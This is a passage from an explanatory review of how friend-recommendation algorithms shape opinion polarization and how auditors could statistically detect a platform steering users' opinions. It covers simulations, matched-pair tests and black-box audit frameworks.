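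Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, examine the order in which a network divides. They simulate 500 users who follow 15 others on average and ignore posts whose opinion differs from their own by more than 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. At each step, users see posts from the accounts they follow and ten recommended posts, and their opinions move towards the average of the posts within range. They may also unfollow the author of a post they ignored and follow the author of a recommended post within range. One recommender chooses authors whose connections overlap with the user's, another chooses posts with opinions similar to the user's, and a third chooses at random.

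To measure whether opinions or links divide first, Zhao and colleagues weight each rise in polarization by how segregated the network already is. The index is near 0 if opinions divide first and near 1 if links do. When users changed their opinions and links at comparable rates, links tended to divide first under the opinion-based recommender, while opinions more typically divided first under the overlap-based one.

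With random recommendations, either opinions or links could divide first, so the order alone doesn't show that a recommender is matching users by opinion. At the same rate of unfollowing, opinions divided first when users moved 5 percent of the way towards the posts they accepted, and links divided first when they moved 0.5 percent. When links divided first, runs without reposting almost always ended in consensus, but a significant proportion of runs with reposting ended in polarization. An auditor would therefore have to know how readily users change their minds and how much they repost before drawing any conclusion from the order.

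This simulation recommends authors through their posts, so it cannot separate friend suggestions from the feed. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* separates the two, using language models as users. Ali Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues gave each of 100 agents a stance on remote work and a level of stubbornness, both described in words. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and the recipients read it and reported their new stances. In the link condition, the researchers added 200 links to the roughly 250 already in the network before the first step and removed none. In the feed condition, they showed each post to four additional agents. In both conditions, they chose agents either by overlap in friends or by a score that also favoured similar opinions.

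Polarization, measured as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, ended at 0.64 without recommendations. It was 0.05 higher when the researchers added links based on overlap in friends. The largest increase was 0.12, in the feed condition that favoured similar opinions. Part of the increase came from agents reading more. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each run after the same number of post deliveries, polarization was 0.68 or 0.69 with added links and between 0.68 and 0.72 with the wider feed. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes led to less polarization than moderate numbers, possibly because they brought more opponents into contact.

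In this simulation, polarization rose even though no link was removed. This does not contradict Wang and Kleinberg's theorem, because the agents do not average opinions. After a post from the opposite side, they moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the language model. After a milder post from their own side, they became more extreme in about a fifth of cases. Neither reaction could occur under an averaging rule. Nobody yet knows whether people react in these ways as often as the agents do.

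The agents also have biases. Across all the combinations of stances tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini raised opinions by an average of 0.022 per post, and a DeepSeek model lowered them by 0.029. An agent in the baseline receives about ten posts per run, so GPT-4.1-mini's bias would raise the average opinion by about 0.2 if it applied to every post. Adding 200 links would nearly double the number of posts. A simulated shift in the average opinion could therefore come from the language model rather than from the recommender's choice of links.

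The choice of opinion rule also matters for content recommendation. Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalization polarizes a population depends largely on the model of opinion dynamics, according to a literature review in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*.

### When the measurement takes place

Real networks also grow while their recommenders run. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a network of two equal groups that starts with 100 users and gains five at every step. Newcomers first meet strangers, preferring similar people, and then meet friends of those new friends. For a limited period, a recommender also suggests links for all users, who accept half of the suggestions.

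Zhang and colleagues measure only the links between users, because the simulated users belong to fixed groups and have no opinions. One measure is homophily, which is the share of a group's links that stay within the group minus the group's share of the population. The starting value of 0.1 means that 60 percent of a group's links are internal when the group is half the population. Suggesting random friends of friends lowered homophily compared with natural growth, and suggesting similar people raised it.

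The finding on friends of friends comes from a simulation in which users keep their old links and accept suggestions from either group equally often. The recommender also does not favour people with many mutual friends, so friends of friends often belong to the other group. Veider and colleagues and Dantas Franco and colleagues found fragmentation under different assumptions. In Veider and colleagues' model, users accept only people who agree with them. In Dantas Franco and colleagues' model, the recommender strongly favours people with many mutual friends, which keeps sending users back to the same circle.

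Some effects persisted after Zhang and colleagues switched the recommender off, because newcomers continued to meet people through links it had created. When the researchers prevented this, homophily returned faster to the level it would have had without recommendations. Suggesting friends of friends made users' numbers of friends more equal at first, but later made them more unequal than under natural growth. The early users had gained many links from the recommender, and they became a shrinking, unusually well-connected minority as newcomers arrived.

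Comparing a network before and after the recommender was introduced was misleading because the network was changing anyway. Clustering, the extent to which a user's friends are friends with each other, was falling as the network grew. The comparison gave an estimate about twice the true effect of suggesting friends of friends. It also showed a fall in clustering for the recommender that suggested similar people, although that recommender had raised clustering. Comparing users who received recommendations with users who did not was also unreliable for some measures, even after correcting for spillover, the effect on users who are only connected to recipients.

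The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Abebe and colleagues, who found that linking friends of friends can make a network less segregated than it was at the start, but more segregated than adding random links would have made it.

### Ordinary effects that look like targeting

If an auditor finds that a platform's system represents its users' political positions, optimizing for relevance alone can explain it. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions*, trained elementary recommenders on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared. The recommenders learned to place users from left to right without being given political labels. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, reached a similar conclusion about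 X's own system, using more than 2.5 million friend suggestions shown to 682 volunteers.

A one-sided shift in opinion is also weak evidence of steering, because random suggestions alone can produce one, as they did in simulations by Dantas Franco and colleagues. Opinion was equally likely to shift to either extreme, but an auditor who saw only one run might suspect that the platform had chosen the side.

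Links created by an old recommender can continue to influence whom people meet after a platform replaces it, as the growing network illustrates. A shift that continues after the change may therefore not be caused by the new recommender.

### Estimating a normal range

An auditor can use simulations to estimate how much opinions might change if a recommender suggested friends for relevance alone. The auditor starts with the platform's network and the best available estimates of users' opinions, then runs several ordinary recommenders many times under different rules for how opinions change. At the end of each run, the auditor records the average, spread and shape of the opinion distribution. If the real change falls well outside the range of simulated results, relevance is a less likely explanation, provided the models are reasonable and outside events did not cause the change.

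The runs should be kept separate. If half of them end near 10 and half near −10, their mean is close to 0, although no run ended there. The range of average opinions across runs then covers almost the whole scale, so even a very large shift could be ordinary for a recommender with no political aim.

The range for polarization can also be wider than the effect the auditor is looking for. In the language-model simulation, the baseline's final polarization had a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, more than the largest average effect of 0.12. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues could still detect the effect because they started each comparison from the same network and opinions. But an auditor cannot rerun a real platform's history without the recommender.

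It is unclear how far such a range applies to a live service. Among the simulations described here in which opinions change, those that report their size used between 100 and 500 users, and most assumed that users accept the system's suggestions. Researchers also have to guess how people respond to a new friend's posts, and opinion models have matched survey data poorly, so there is little reason to trust any one rule. An auditor could choose a model that reproduces the observed change, but other models might reproduce it equally well with a different recommender.

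A platform could also steer opinion while staying within the range of effects that relevance-only recommenders produce. These recommenders differ widely in how they affect opinion, so an owner could test several that predict friendships about equally well and adopt the one that moves opinion in a preferred direction. Each suggestion would still look relevant. To detect this, an auditor would need to know which alternatives the company tested and why it chose the one it did.

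## Statistical signals that could reveal targeting

An auditor who cannot see a company's internal tests can still look for patterns in the friend suggestions it shows and in its users' opinions. Researchers have published a few methods for detecting manipulated opinions, but most are designed to catch outsiders or dishonest users. To detect steering by the platform itself through friend suggestions, the auditor has to work out from the theory what traces to expect.

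### Four possible signals and their innocent explanations

The most direct signal would be recommendations that consistently push opinion in one direction. Amelkin and Singh's link score estimates how far a new link would move the weighted average opinion. If a platform is targeting that average, its suggestions should move it towards the platform's preferred side more often than equally relevant alternatives would. This signal is inferred from the score, and nobody appears to have published a test that uses it. The same pattern can also occur without targeting. For example, if supporters of a new tax log in more often than opponents and accept more requests, a ranker that predicts acceptance will suggest supporters more often.

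Amelkin and Singh mention detecting outside attacks by checking whether users' opinions have changed in the pattern that an attacker would produce by maximizing influence. Similarly, an auditor could calculate which links a platform would suggest if it were steering opinions, then count how many of them it did suggest. A large overlap would be suspicious, but a small one would be weak evidence against steering, because the auditor has to guess the platform's goal and many different sets of links can serve the same goal almost equally well.

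Unusual suggestions might also go mainly to influential users, whose new links move the average opinion most. This too is an inference from the link score. Central users probably receive more suggestions anyway, because they tend to be active, so the auditor should check whether the suggestions they receive push opinion in a different direction from those shown to equally active but less central users.

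The accounts that a platform suggests are also likely to be popular for ordinary reasons. In *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, Aiello and Barbieri (2017) compared links that users of the blogging platform Tumblr made after a suggestion with links they made on their own. The median number of followers was about ten times higher for the suggested blogs. Aiello and Barbieri explain that the recommender picks popular and well-connected blogs by design.

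A change in suggestions when an issue becomes contested, such as in the weeks before a referendum, could be another signal. This is also an inference for friend suggestions, but Graham and Andrejevic (2024) published a similar finding about posts. They compared engagement with posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, before and after he endorsed Donald Trump on July 13, 2024. Views of his posts rose by 138 percent, retweets by 238 percent and likes by 186 percent. For other prominent political accounts, the increases were 57, 152 and 130 percent. Relative to those accounts, his views therefore rose by about half, his retweets by a third and his likes by a quarter.

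A change to X's algorithm could have caused this, but so could public interest in Musk's endorsement, which came shortly after an attempt to assassinate Trump. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody can be sure without access to the company's systems.

Friend suggestions can also change because the users have changed. Tumblr's recommender relied at first on the topics users chose when they signed up, and suggested more friends of friends as they followed more blogs. If a contested issue brought in many newcomers, the average suggestion would change even if the algorithm stayed the same. An auditor can reduce this problem by tracking the same users throughout. Aiello and Barbieri made a similar check by repeating their analyses only on users whose networks had reached a given size.

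The last signal is a change in opinions that goes beyond what a model of the network predicts. A published method can find such changes, though it was not designed to detect steering by a platform. News is the obvious alternative explanation, since it can change many people's minds at once without spreading through friendships.

### A matched-pair test

In an invented example, an auditor tests for a push in one direction by pairing a suggestion that the platform showed a user with an equally relevant candidate that it could have shown the same user but did not. Equally relevant here means that the user is equally likely to accept and value either candidate. The auditor then uses the link score to find which of the two would push the weighted average opinion higher. In a network of mutual friendships with equal weights, this is the candidate with the higher opinion.

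If the platform chooses without regard to opinion, the shown candidate should be the one with the greater upward push in about half of the pairs. For n independent pairs in which this share is p, the test statistic is

z = (p − 0.5) / (0.5 / √n)

Chance alone produces a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5 percent of audits, so auditors commonly treat a value outside that range as significant.

Suppose the share is 52 percent. With 10,000 pairs, the denominator is 0.005 and z is 4. Chance would produce a result this extreme in about one audit in 16,000. With 400 pairs, the denominator is 0.025 and z is 0.8, which is well within the range expected from chance.

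To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true share of 52 percent at the 5 percent level, the auditor needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02]² ≈ 4,900

pairs. If the true share were 51 percent, the auditor would need about 19,600. A study with a few hundred volunteers could collect this many suggestions, but they would probably not be independent.

A platform may suggest the same popular account to many users, so the pairs may not be independent. Suppose the 10,000 pairs include only 100 different shown candidates, each suggested to 100 users. If every pair with the same shown candidate gives the same result, the auditor effectively has 100 observations, and z falls from 4 to 0.4, which is not significant. If the correlation between such pairs is 0.1, the sample is equivalent to about 920 independent pairs, and z is about 1.2, which is also not significant.

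The auditor should also choose the opinion question in advance. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated questions at the 5 percent level on a platform that targets none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

A highly significant result can support a claim of targeting even if the effect on opinion is very small. Suppose the candidates in each pair differ by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the recommender chooses the higher one 52 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, the average opinion of suggested friends rises by 0.01, and the midpoint between the user and the new friend rises by 0.005. Zhang and colleagues cite accounts that more than half of all links come from recommendations. If half of a network's links came from this recommender, the weighted average would rise by only 0.0025 before users influenced each other's opinions further.

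A platform that wanted to polarize its users could pass this test by suggesting higher-opinion friends to users above the average and lower-opinion friends to users below it, keeping the overall share at 50 percent. To detect this, the auditor would have to test the two groups separately. But an ordinary recommender may produce the same pattern, because people often prefer friends who agree with them.

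In the plain-averaging model, new friendships cannot change the average opinion, so an auditor who trusted that model would need to compare the candidates' effects on something else, such as polarization.

### How a flawed relevance model causes a false alarm

The matched-pair test depends on the auditor's estimate of relevance. Suppose the auditor's model omits how recently each candidate was active, while the platform's ranker takes it into account. In 80 percent of pairs, the candidates are equally active and each is equally likely to appear. In the other 20 percent, one candidate is more active and the platform always shows that one. If the more active candidate also has the higher opinion in 60 percent of those pairs, the overall share is

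0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52

With 10,000 independent pairs, z is again 4, even though the platform doesn't use opinion to make its recommendations. A million pairs would give a z of 40, so a larger sample makes the mistake more convincing. Before claiming that there is targeting, the auditor should work out how large a missing factor would have to be to explain the result. In this example, a modest difference in activity is enough to explain it.

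Using the platform's own relevance scores would solve this problem but could introduce another. If the company has trained its ranker to favour links that change opinions, those scores may already include the effect the auditor is looking for. Suppose the ranker gives extra points to candidates with high opinions. A low-opinion candidate will then score the same as a high-opinion one only if they are a better match in other respects. An auditor who pairs candidates with equal scores would therefore treat the platform's preference as part of relevance and might find no bias. A formal compliance test, in which a regulator checks a platform's output against a fixed rule, also needs a definition of relevance that the platform cannot adjust.

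It is also hard to know how users would have responded to candidates they never saw. Logs of past suggestions record responses only to the candidates the platform showed, so the relevance of the others has to be estimated. If the platform has long avoided suggesting a certain group to certain users, there may be almost no data on which to base that estimate.

A platform's random choices can help an auditor detect targeting, but only if they occur at the stage where targeting would happen. Tumblr displayed four suggested blogs at a time and picked new ones at random from a larger pool when the user refreshed the page. Any differences between the displayed blogs and the rest of the pool would therefore be due to chance. Targeting would more likely occur when the system formed the pool, so the auditor should compare blogs in the pool with similar ones just outside it.

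Another check is to repeat the test on a question where the platform has no plausible reason to steer opinion, such as whether users prefer cats or dogs. If the share is 52 percent there too, the relevance model is probably at fault. A share of 50 percent would be reassuring about the model but not conclusive, because the model might lack a factor that is related to politics but not to pets.

### A test for users who misreport their opinions

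Some published tests start with users' opinions instead of the platform's suggestions. *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (Jalan and Papachristou, 2026) considers users who act as if they held a different inner opinion to influence their friends. Its test assumes that opinions follow the Friedkin-Johnsen rule and have settled, then calculates the inner opinions that would have produced the ones people express.

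In the plain-averaging version, user i's inner opinion is

sᵢ = (1 + dᵢ)zᵢ − Σⱼ zⱼ

where zᵢ is the user's expressed opinion, dᵢ is their number of friends and the sum runs over those friends' expressed opinions. The platform calculates sᵢ for every user and uses a t-test to compare the mean with an expected value, perhaps from historical data. If the difference is too large to attribute to chance, the test reports manipulation.

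Suppose Ana's inner opinion is 1 and Ben's is 0.3, but Ben acts as if his were 0 to pull Ana further down. Their expressed opinions settle at 2/3 and 1/3. For Ben, the formula gives 2 × 1/3 − 2/3 = 0, which is the opinion he pretended to have. The recovered mean is 0.50, while the true mean is 0.65. Two people are too few for a useful test, but in a large network a difference like this would be easy to detect.

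Jalan and Papachristou tested the method on two real networks, one of 548 Twitter users who had discussed a 2013 election in Delhi and one of 556 Reddit users who had discussed politics. They estimated inner opinions from the text of posts, then chose users at random to misreport and simulated the result. In five runs at the 5 percent significance level, the test always detected manipulation when some users misreported and never reported it when everyone was honest.

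These error rates were measured under favorable conditions. Jalan and Papachristou gave the test the true network, the true weight that users placed on their own opinions, and the true mean of the inner opinions. With these inputs, the recovered mean exactly equals the expected mean when nobody misreports, so a false alarm is impossible. In practice, the expected mean would come from older data, so a real change in public opinion could look like manipulation. The test could also miss two groups that exaggerate in opposite directions, because their effects on the mean would cancel.

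Measurement error is another problem. The Twitter users averaged about 13 friends. With equal weights, an error of 0.05 in the expressed opinion of a user with 13 friends becomes an error of 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 in their recovered inner opinion. Such errors partly cancel in the mean, but they increase the spread of the recovered opinions, so the t-test becomes less sensitive.

The test also cannot detect a platform that changes links. Ida, Jon, Kim and Lea, from the earlier example, have inner opinions of 0.8, 0, 0.2 and 1. After the platform links Ida and Kim, the four express opinions of 0.514, 0.257, 0.486 and 0.743. Ida now has two friends, so her recovered opinion is

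3 × 0.514 − 0.257 − 0.486 ≈ 0.8

Because nobody has lied, the formula also recovers the other three users' true inner opinions, as long as the auditor knows the current network. The recovered opinions still average 0.5, so the test detects no manipulation, even though the new link has increased polarization.

Using an outdated network would not help. If the auditor didn't know about the new link, the recovered opinions would be 0.771 for Ida and 0.229 for Kim, but the mean would still be 0.5. Each friendship adds the difference between two users' expressed opinions to one recovered opinion and subtracts it from the other. So with the equal weights that Jalan and Papachristou used in this test, the recovered and expressed opinions have the same mean, whatever the links are.

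The recovered opinions of individual users could still help explain a change. If users' expressed opinions have changed but their recovered inner opinions have not, then under the model the change came from the network. This would support the claim that recommendations changed what users express, provided the model is right and the new links came from recommendations. It would not show why the platform suggested those links.

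Jalan and Papachristou also propose a way to identify the users who misreport. It predicts each user's inner opinion from characteristics such as their position in the network, then flags the users whose recovered opinions differ most from the prediction. This method is also designed to find dishonest users, so it would not identify a platform that had not changed people's inner opinions.

### Changes in opinion that the network does not explain

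*A Distance Measure for the Analysis of Polar Opinion Dynamics* (Amelkin, Singh and Bogdanov, 2015) presents a way to detect unusual changes in opinion. The method divides users into supporters, opponents and neutral users at two points in time. It then calculates a distance between the two snapshots, which measures how hard it would be for the opinions in the first to spread through the network and produce the second. Spreading an opinion through people who share it adds little to the distance, while spreading it through opponents adds a lot. The distance is large when many people adopt an opinion that is rare among those around them.

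To find anomalies, the researchers divide each cost by the number of users with an opinion and look for sudden peaks. If dₜ is the rescaled cost at time t, the anomaly score is

Sₜ = (dₜ − dₜ₋₁) + (dₜ − dₜ₊₁)

The score is high when the change at time t is more costly than the changes just before and after it. Because the formula includes the following period, an auditor can identify an anomaly only after that period ends.

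The researchers tested the score on 300 snapshots of a simulated network with 30,000 users. In normal periods, neutral users who had the chance to form an opinion adopted one from their neighbours with a probability of 8 percent and a random one with a probability of 0.1 percent. In anomalous periods, the probabilities were 7 and 1.1 percent. The total was 8.1 percent in both cases, so counting how many people had formed an opinion would not reveal the difference.

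Amelkin and colleagues' method detected 83 percent of the anomalies at a false-positive rate of 30 percent. The next best method, which counts the users whose opinions differ between snapshots, detected 40 percent. But that false-positive rate is too high to support an accusation, because if one period in 50 is anomalous, about 95 percent of the alarms will be false.

The method was also applied to political tweets by about 10,000 Twitter users between 2008 and 2011. For the topic "Obama", its results differed noticeably from those of simpler measures around the time of the economic stimulus bill and the introduction of the Affordable Care Act, both of which divided Americans sharply. This suggests that the method can detect polarizing events, which is a problem for an auditor looking for steering. Ordinary political argument is most likely to cause a false alarm during such events, when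 a platform would also have the most reason to steer.

Amelkin and Singh later cited this method as one way for a platform to detect an outside attack, along with monitoring the average opinion for unusual changes. It suits that purpose because an outsider can introduce opinions that the network would not have spread. A platform that suggests links, however, changes the paths along which opinions spread. If the auditor includes the new links, opinions that arrive through them look like normal influence between friends.

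An auditor could calculate the cost with the old links and again with the new ones. A much lower cost with the new links would suggest that they help explain how opinions spread. This comparison is untested, and it would at most support a claim that the new links had an effect. Users also make links on their own, often with people whose opinions they have already begun to share.

### Inferring the recommender from what users do

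Outsiders often cannot see which suggestions a platform has shown. Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this?*, tried to identify a hidden recommender from users' behaviour alone. They simulate what each recommender on a list of candidates would have shown. For each candidate, they train a model to predict users' next actions from their past behaviour and the simulated suggestions. They treat the candidate whose model predicts best on new data as the most plausible recommender.

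To check such an answer, researchers need data from a network whose recommender they know, but these data are scarce. The team therefore used a database of academic papers, treating authors as users and co-authorship as their interactions. They trained a model of how authors choose collaborators, then used it to generate artificial collaborations for 2020 under several known recommenders. In most cases, the method correctly identified the recommender used. The exception was an artificial recommender that used information about authors' future behaviour, which no real platform could have.

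*Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations* (Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed results for data generated with LightGCN, a recommender that learns from patterns in past interactions. The table shows how well the model predicted the data under each assumption. A lower loss means the model gave a higher probability to what actually happened.

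| Assumed recommender | Loss (± standard deviation) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LightGCN (correct) | 0.090 ± 0.058 | 98.4% |
| NAIS, based on similarity between items | 0.145 ± 0.090 | 96.4% |
| Artificial recommender with future information | 0.155 ± 0.095 | 95.4% |
| Popular papers matched to the author's topics | 0.412 ± 0.110 | 85.1% |
| No recommender | 0.428 ± 0.053 | 84.5% |
| Popular papers | 0.477 ± 0.204 | 75.6% |

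The method clearly separated LightGCN from simple lists of popular papers. The gap between LightGCN and NAIS was much smaller, at 0.055, less than the standard deviation of either result across the five test runs. A recommender that steers opinion might differ from a relevance-only version in only a few percent of its suggestions, so telling those two apart would probably be even harder.

The auditor's list must also include the right recommender. If it contains only relevance-based systems, the method will select one of them even when the platform is steering. To test for targeting, an auditor would have to add recommenders that favour particular opinions and show that one of them predicts behaviour better than the relevance-based ones. Even then, a recommender that favours high opinion values might fit best because it happens to reflect something else, such as how active people are.

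### Why equal treatment proves little

A simpler test is to compare how often the platform recommends each political side, but equal rates are only weak evidence against steering. Chen and Zaman (2024) found in *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* that a visibility policy designed to move opinion in one direction can look politically neutral.

A platform could suggest equal numbers of accounts from each side and still favor one side. For example, it might show 50 accounts from one side to influential users and 50 from the other to people with few followers. The two sets of suggestions could then have very different effects on the average opinion weighted by influence. To detect this, an auditor would have to weight each suggestion by its likely effect, which requires a model of who influences whom.

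Unequal counts are weak evidence too, because the two sides may behave differently. On X's Community Notes, users add context to posts they consider misleading. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that the program flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They conclude that political bias cannot explain the difference, because a flag required agreement among a diverse group of users and Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform. Similarly, a recommender might suggest one side less often because more of that side's accounts have broken the platform's rules.

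Low polarization doesn't prove balance either. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks*, Papachristou and Kleinberg (2025) point out that people can express similar opinions even when the outcome depends heavily on one group. They use the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to split each person's expressed opinion into two parts, one from each group's inner opinions. Their measure, consensus disparity, is the sum of the squared differences between these parts.

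A network of liberal and conservative political blogs had low polarization but high disparity, so the two groups' influences were largely cancelling out, and a change in either group's participation could have shifted the outcome. This pattern does not show which group had more influence. For example, when Ana and Ben have inner opinions of 1 and 0 and become friends, polarization is about 0.06, while disparity, measured from the midpoint of the scale, is 0.5, even though they influence each other equally.

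Disparity can also stay the same when a platform changes the network's links. In the blog example, every liberal blog has the same inner opinion and every conservative blog has the opposite one. If the auditor knows which side each blog is on, the formula gives the same disparity for any pattern of mutual links.

### No validation on a live platform

Nobody appears to have validated a detector of steering on a live social network. Jalan and Papachristou simulated the manipulation they were trying to detect, and Guidotti and colleagues generated their own interactions. Amelkin and colleagues used real tweets, but they compared their results with political events rather than known cases of steering.

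The closest result comes from Aiello and Barbieri, who had access to Tumblr's records of its suggestions. They classified a link as recommended if the user created it shortly after seeing the suggestion, and as spontaneous otherwise. Using 100,000 links of each kind, they trained a model to tell them apart from simple features, including the number of followers, the number of shared contacts and the age of the account. Given one link of each kind, the model would correctly identify the recommended one about 80 percent of the time.

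This shows that a real recommender can leave a recognizable pattern in a network. An outside auditor could use a similar model to estimate which links came from suggestions, then test whether those links favour one side. But Aiello and Barbieri did not test for steering, and they had no information about users' opinions. The labels are also imperfect, because someone who remembers a suggestion and follows the account a week later is counted as having found it independently.

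Researchers with access to a platform's records could test a detector without steering anyone. They could copy the real suggestions, replace a small share with ones that push opinion in a chosen direction, and measure how often the detector finds the steering. To measure false alarms, they could run it on copies where the replacements were chosen without regard to opinion. The original records would not be a reliable baseline, because nobody outside the company would know whether they already contained steering.

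## Audits that use the platform's own data

An auditor with access to a platform's recommender can run it on chosen inputs instead of guessing whom it might have suggested. Researchers have designed procedures for such audits, though for content feeds rather than friend suggestions. The procedures need only black-box access, meaning the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs but cannot look inside the system. The company can therefore keep its algorithm secret, and the procedures still work after the algorithm changes.

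### Changing one input at a time

Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, start from rules that require an algorithm to behave similarly for a given pair of inputs. In one example, the medical articles about COVID-19 that users see must not depend on their politics. The auditor invents two users who differ only in their politics, runs the algorithm on both and compares the feeds.

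Two feeds will rarely be identical, so the auditor needs a standard for "similar". Cen and Shah count two feeds as similar enough if nobody could confidently tell from users' later decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated, which feed they had seen. The auditor can check this without observing any decisions, because the algorithm's inputs can affect decisions only through the feed. Decisions therefore contain no more information about the inputs than the feed does, so it is enough to show that the feeds themselves can't be confidently told apart.

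The comparison is a hypothesis test, a rule for choosing between two explanations of the data while limiting the risk of error. The auditor assumes the algorithm draws each item in a feed from a distribution with parameters θ, such as an average and a spread. The null hypothesis is that θ is the same for both inputs, and the alternative is that it differs.

The auditor sees only the items, so it has to estimate θ from them. An estimator is unbiased if its estimates are right on average, and the minimum-variance unbiased estimator is the unbiased one whose estimates vary least. Cen and Shah liken it to the "most gullible user", who believes exactly what the feed implies. A stubborn user resembles a biased estimator, and someone who only skims headlines resembles one whose estimates vary more.

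The platform fails the test if

(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

Here θ̃ and θ̃′ are the estimates from the two feeds, m is the number of items in each feed, r is the number of parameters, and ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can estimate θ from a feed. The last term is the value that a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − ε.

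The formula is simpler when the only unknown is the average of normally distributed items with a known standard deviation σ. The Fisher information is then 1/σ². With ε at 5 percent, the platform fails if the two averages differ by at least

2.77σ / √m

According to the main theorem, as feeds become very long, a platform whose two feeds come from the same distribution has at most an ε probability of failing the test. The theorem assumes that the algorithm draws items independently from a distribution in a regular exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distributions. It also evaluates I at the midpoint of the true parameters, which the auditor doesn't know, so the practical version uses an estimate. When there is only one parameter, no other unbiased test is better at detecting real differences.

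The test limits false accusations, but a platform that passes may still treat the two users differently. With 30 items per feed and a standard deviation of 0.2, a platform fails only if the measured difference between the feeds exceeds 0.10. If the true difference is 0.10, the test misses it about half the time.

Because the limit depends on the Fisher information, platforms also have a reason to diversify feeds. More varied content provides less information about the average behind it, so the limit rises with the standard deviation, σ. When σ is 0.3, the limit in this example is 0.15 instead of 0.10. Cen and Shah prove that compliance can cost a platform nothing if its revenue doesn't depend on how varied the feed is and it has enough varied content to choose from.

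This result is mixed for an auditor looking for steering, because users may see more points of view but the platform can keep a larger gap between the averages. If one of the feeds is a fixed baseline, the auditor can limit this by calculating the Fisher information from the baseline, so that the platform gains nothing by diversifying only its own feed.

### Comparing the real feed with a reference

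A rule that compares two kinds of user cannot detect a platform that pushes everyone in the same direction, because both feeds shift together. To detect that, the auditor needs to know what the same user would have seen from a different system. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, use a baseline feed drawn from content the user has agreed to see, such as posts by friends and followed accounts. The auditor runs both the real algorithm and the baseline for each test user, then applies nearly the same test, failing the platform if any user's two feeds differ too much.

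Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, extend the comparison over time. In their terms, the filtered feed is what the platform shows a user, and the reference feed is what it would show if it kept to its agreement with that user. In their example, the platform's objective combines personalization, advertising revenue and a "selfish" part, such as the value of running a social experiment on the user. The objective for the reference feed omits the selfish part.

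In their model, the type of each new item depends on the type of the one before. Let Qᵤ(i, j) be the probability that the platform follows an item of type i with one of type j for user u, and let Pᵤ(i, j) be the same probability in the reference feed. The overall difference between the feeds is

V = average over users of [ maximum over i of Σⱼ |Pᵤ(i, j) − Qᵤ(i, j)| ]

The null hypothesis is that V is at most ε₁, and the alternative is that V is at least ε₂, which is larger. The test therefore tolerates small differences. If V lies between the two thresholds, the test may give either answer.

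To pass a platform, the auditor must have seen every type of item many times in both feeds. If the algorithm picked at random from ten equally common types, showing each one even once would take about 29 items on average. With 1,000 types, it would take about 7,500. A type that makes up one item in 10,000 takes 10,000 items on average to appear.

The number of times each type must appear depends on the thresholds. Halving ε₂ while keeping ε₁ the same makes one part of Huleihel and Refael's bound sixteen times larger. Adding users reduces some parts of the bound, but not those that come from tolerating small differences. The bound contains unspecified constants, so an auditor can use it to see how the requirement grows but not to calculate the actual number.

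A platform could pass a single test by behaving well only while the auditor is watching. Collecting data over time addresses this weakness and makes small differences easier to detect. In the simpler test of averages, 100 independent feeds of 30 items per user would lower the limit from 0.10 to 0.01. Huleihel and Refael still assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout each testing period and that the auditor decides in advance how much data to collect. They leave to future work a version in which the auditor reaches a verdict as the data arrive.

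They also prefer averaging over users to judging a platform by its most gullible user. Anyone could trigger false alarms by creating fake accounts that look extremely gullible, and a rule based on the worst case might forbid even slow, natural changes of opinion. Cen and Shah instead test each pair of inputs separately, because a good average can hide bad treatment of a minority.

A platform could run Huleihel and Refael's test itself to find problems before a regulator does, or supply anonymized feeds to an outside auditor. A self-audit is easier because the company already has the data, but outsiders would have to trust the company's choice of reference and its report of the result. No one has yet tried the test on real social media content.

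### Adapting the test to friend suggestions

The following adaptation of these procedures is new and untested. The natural baseline is a version of the recommender that uses only relevance. Content the user has agreed to see cannot serve as the baseline, because the user has not yet chosen the suggested friends. With access to both versions of the recommender, the auditor does not need to find equally relevant pairs of candidates, as matched-pair testing requires.

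The platform runs the two versions on the same user at the same moment, and each produces 30 suggestions. The auditor then scores the opinion of every suggested person from 0 to 1. If these scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is again 2.77 × 0.2 / √30 ≈ 0.10. If the people suggested to Mina average 0.56 in the real list and 0.50 in the relevance-only list, the gap is 0.06 and the platform passes. If the averages for Omar are 0.65 and 0.50, the gap is 0.15 and the platform fails.

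The theorem assumes independent draws, which fits these lists poorly because both versions will often suggest the same people. Suppose 24 of Mina's 30 suggestions appear in both lists, and the other six people in the real list have opinions 0.5 higher on average than the six they replace. The gap between the full lists is 6 × 0.5 / 30 = 0.10, just under the limit. If the auditor compares only the six suggestions that differ, the gap is 0.5 and the limit is 0.23, so the platform clearly fails.

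### When every user passes and the network still moves

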